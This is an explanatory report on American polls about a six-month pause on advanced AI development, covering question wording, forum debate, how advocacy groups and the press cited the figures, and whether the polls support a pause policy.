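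On 5 April 2023, two days after the first survey, a summary of it appeared on two forums about risks from AI. Its author put the 69% in the title but warned that the question mentioned a thousand technology leaders and their fears, which might have influenced the answers. The author compared groups only by eye and saw no clear effect of age on support for the pause. In June, when YouGov used the short wording, older people were clearly more supportive.

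One commenter criticized the question's wording because it gave the case for a pause but not the case against. Another replied by citing YouGov's experiment on wording and accepted the company's conclusion that wording had little effect, though the experiment was too small to establish that.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the answers meant anything. One argued that people will always give an answer about a concept they know nothing about, but that such answers are easily swayed and won't affect how anyone votes. Someone replied that most people have no "real beliefs" on most topics, and that the result at least suggested how worried the public would be if AI became a bigger issue. Another commenter compared this to climate change, saying that over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had not surged. In response, someone pointed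 out that green parties tend to oppose nuclear power, so voters who care about the climate may still have reasons to avoid them.

A few people asked what a pause would involve. One pointed to an Ipsos survey in which only 44% supported a temporary government ban on using AI systems, although such a ban would have gone much further than the pause letter by taking away existing products. Another thought the simplest way to enforce a pause was to cut off the supply of advanced chips, which China was unlikely to accept and which might even provoke a war. YouGov's question did not prompt respondents to consider such drawbacks.

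One commenter was pleased that the parties did not seem to disagree about AI. Another guessed that caution about AI would eventually become a liberal cause. By 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were.

### What campaign groups cited

The Future of Life Institute did not mention polls when it listed the effects of its own letter, although it had the most obvious use for them. The list, in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Jones, 2023), included European lawmakers, standards organisations, a Senate hearing and press coverage. The newsletter is dated 31 March but covers events from mid-April, by which time YouGov had published its first results.

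In May, the institute's director of US policy, Landon Klein, said public perception was "consistent with the need to take action", according to NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds*. Klein was commenting on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future. That figure measures worry about AI, which people can have without wanting a pause.

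The six months proposed in the letter ran out in September 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) referred to polls showing "Americans' preference for a slowdown", without a figure or a source. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, close to the 82% in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had signed the letter, said "multiple subsequent surveys" had confirmed the public's concern. YouGov had by then asked about a six-month pause four times and found majority support each time, but the statement did not mention this.

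The institute later ran its own survey of 2,000 adults, published in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, the consumer group Public Citizen quotes that survey's finding that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Public Citizen also cites the AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey, but its long list of polls does not include YouGov's pause question.

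PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, also left YouGov's question out of *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, as that page stood in October 2024. It cited two other polls about a pause:

- **Rethink Priorities:** PauseAI gave support as 50%, one point below the published estimate.
- **The Sentience Institute:** PauseAI reported that 69.1% supported a six-month pause. It did not say that respondents had first read YouGov's description of the pause letter, so its readers got a figure from the letter wording without the caveat.

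The Campaign for AI Safety, another advocacy group, ran its own surveys in 2023. AI Impacts was uncertain about their quality and kept them out of its main list.

These groups may simply have preferred higher or newer figures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% wanted to slow AI down, which makes a better headline than the smaller majority that supported a pause in YouGov's short version of the question. But PauseAI and Public Citizen both cite the institute's survey without mentioning that only 49% supported a legally enforced pause.

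### The 69% in the press

Writers who opposed restrictions on AI used the 69% figure too. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* reported that "almost 70 percent" of respondents to YouGov's April survey endorsed a six-month pause. It quoted the end of the question but not the introduction. The next paragraph described the pause letter, but readers could not tell that respondents had read about it too. The article mentions a meeting on 12 June, so YouGov had already published the lower results of its second survey when the article appeared. Reason used the 69% figure as an example of public fear, before arguing that AI offered "far more to cheer than to fear".

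The two-thirds support reported in *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* (Wodecki, 2023) came from a six-country survey by the company Sortlist, not from YouGov. The survey was published four days after YouGov's first. A quarter of its respondents trusted the pause letter more because Elon Musk had signed it. Naming a letter's supporters can therefore affect answers, though YouGov's introduction did not name Musk.

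### One survey, several sets of figures

The AI Policy Institute commissioned the July survey and YouGov conducted it, as the institute's press release and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported. The Miami radio station WIOD called it "a new poll from YouGov" in *Poll* (2023) and did not mention the institute. PauseAI also credited the survey to YouGov alone.

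The figures varied as well:

| Source | Organisations named | Slow down / speed up | AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (press release) | Both | 72% / 8% | 83% |
| AI Impacts (list of polls) | Both | 72% / 12%, or 82% / 8% for going "slowly and deliberately" | 86% |
| Washington Examiner | Both | 82% / 8% | 86% |
| PauseAI | YouGov | 72% / 8% | 83% |
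| WIOD | YouGov | Not reported | Not reported |

The figures in the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* differ from those in the press release, but they match the more detailed results on AI Impacts' list, where 28% thought an accidental catastrophe extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, a total of 86%. However, the newspaper wrongly reported the 82% who wanted to go "slowly and deliberately" as people who wanted to slow AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives another pair of figures, 72% to 15%, for a longer version of the question about slowing down. The institute may have asked that question in more than one way.

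Failing to name the AI Policy Institute as the client matters more than a difference of a few points, because the client chooses a poll's subject and which results to promote. Readers who see only YouGov's name may assume that a neutral company made those choices. They may also confuse this survey with YouGov's own surveys about a pause.

In its summary, AI Impacts misprinted strong support in August as 58% instead of 36%. An attentive reader could have caught the error from the summary alone, because the four printed answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody unsure. AI Impacts was otherwise careful with YouGov's results. It noted in its list that the 69% came after "a pro-pause message" and left that result out of the summary.

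### From the polls to a policy

Campaigners rarely spelled out how poll results were supposed to justify a pause. The argument needs something like these four premises:

1. Most Americans say they support a six-month pause.
2. Their answers reflect a considered view.
3. That view applies to the pause that the letter proposed.
4. Governments should give such views weight.

The first premise holds for YouGov's surveys, though other pollsters found support closer to half. The second and third are much harder to defend.

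Support for a pause may not have been a considered view, since most Americans had probably given AI policy little thought in 2023. AI Impacts, citing Gallup, reports that fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. But people who put another issue first, such as inflation, can still hold firm views on AI. In a Fox News poll listed by AI Impacts, 56% were concerned about AI, yet AI ranked 13th of 16 issues. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

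Some answers about AI depended heavily on the question, which supports Rethink Priorities' worry about "pseudo-opinions". When Public First asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction within a hundred years, with six options to choose from, the median answer was 1%. When Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, the median was 15%. Support for a pause varied much less, and Rethink Priorities called it "robust" across different framings.

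However, steady totals do not prove that individuals have steady views, because YouGov drew a new sample for each survey. If many people answered on impulse, and their impulses leaned towards caution, the totals would look much the same each time. A better test would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later, or after they had heard both sides.

People can also support a pause in a poll without doing anything more, and few seem to have acted on their concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and because such messages do not relate to people's own lives. This suggests that politicians had little reason to fear supporters of a pause, though the argument concerns extinction messages in general and does not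 show that those supporters were insincere.

The weakest premise is that respondents were giving a view about the pause in the letter, because YouGov never mentioned GPT-4, verification or a government moratorium. Rethink Priorities noticed a possible sign of this problem in its own poll, where Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want a federal agency to regulate AI, but the parties did not clearly differ on a pause. One explanation it offered was that people imagined companies pausing voluntarily. If so, some of that support might disappear once the government had to enforce the pause.

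The Existential Risk Observatory, which also favours caution, came closer to the letter's proposal. For *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* (2023), it asked whether development beyond GPT-4 should be paused and whether the government should enforce a moratorium. About 85% of those who opposed the pause also opposed enforcement. That is unsurprising, and the premise depends on how many supporters of the pause would accept enforcement. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the group says its past studies found that people who know about the risk of extinction from AI "often" support a government-mandated pause. But most Americans were still unaware of that risk when this later post was published.

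Voters rarely work out the details of policy on any subject, so advocates have a good reply to the complaint that the public hasn't done so for a pause. Voters can reasonably say that a technology worries them and leave officials to decide which training runs to stop and how to check compliance. On this view, a government can learn from a poll which direction people want, and it would be unfair to demand more of AI polls than of polls about banking or medicines.

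Low priority need not be permanent, either. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) that polls often show majority support years before politicians act, and gave marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. But two of its examples also show that majority support can last for decades without producing a law. Many states have legalised marijuana, but Congress has enacted neither term limits for its members nor universal health insurance.

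Later polls support the guess on the forums in 2023 that people would become more worried as they heard more about AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% gave that answer in an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026. In August 2025, Verasight found 67% in favour of pausing the development of systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% against. That pause has no fixed end, which makes it a bigger demand than the six-month pause in YouGov's surveys. However, Verasight's question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no opponents, a flaw that readers had also found in YouGov's first survey.

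Even if the direction of public opinion is clear, a pause is only one possible response, and YouGov did not ask its 2023 respondents to choose between a pause and other policies. Rethink Priorities expected Americans to be receptive to "well-designed government regulation" but thought more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered.
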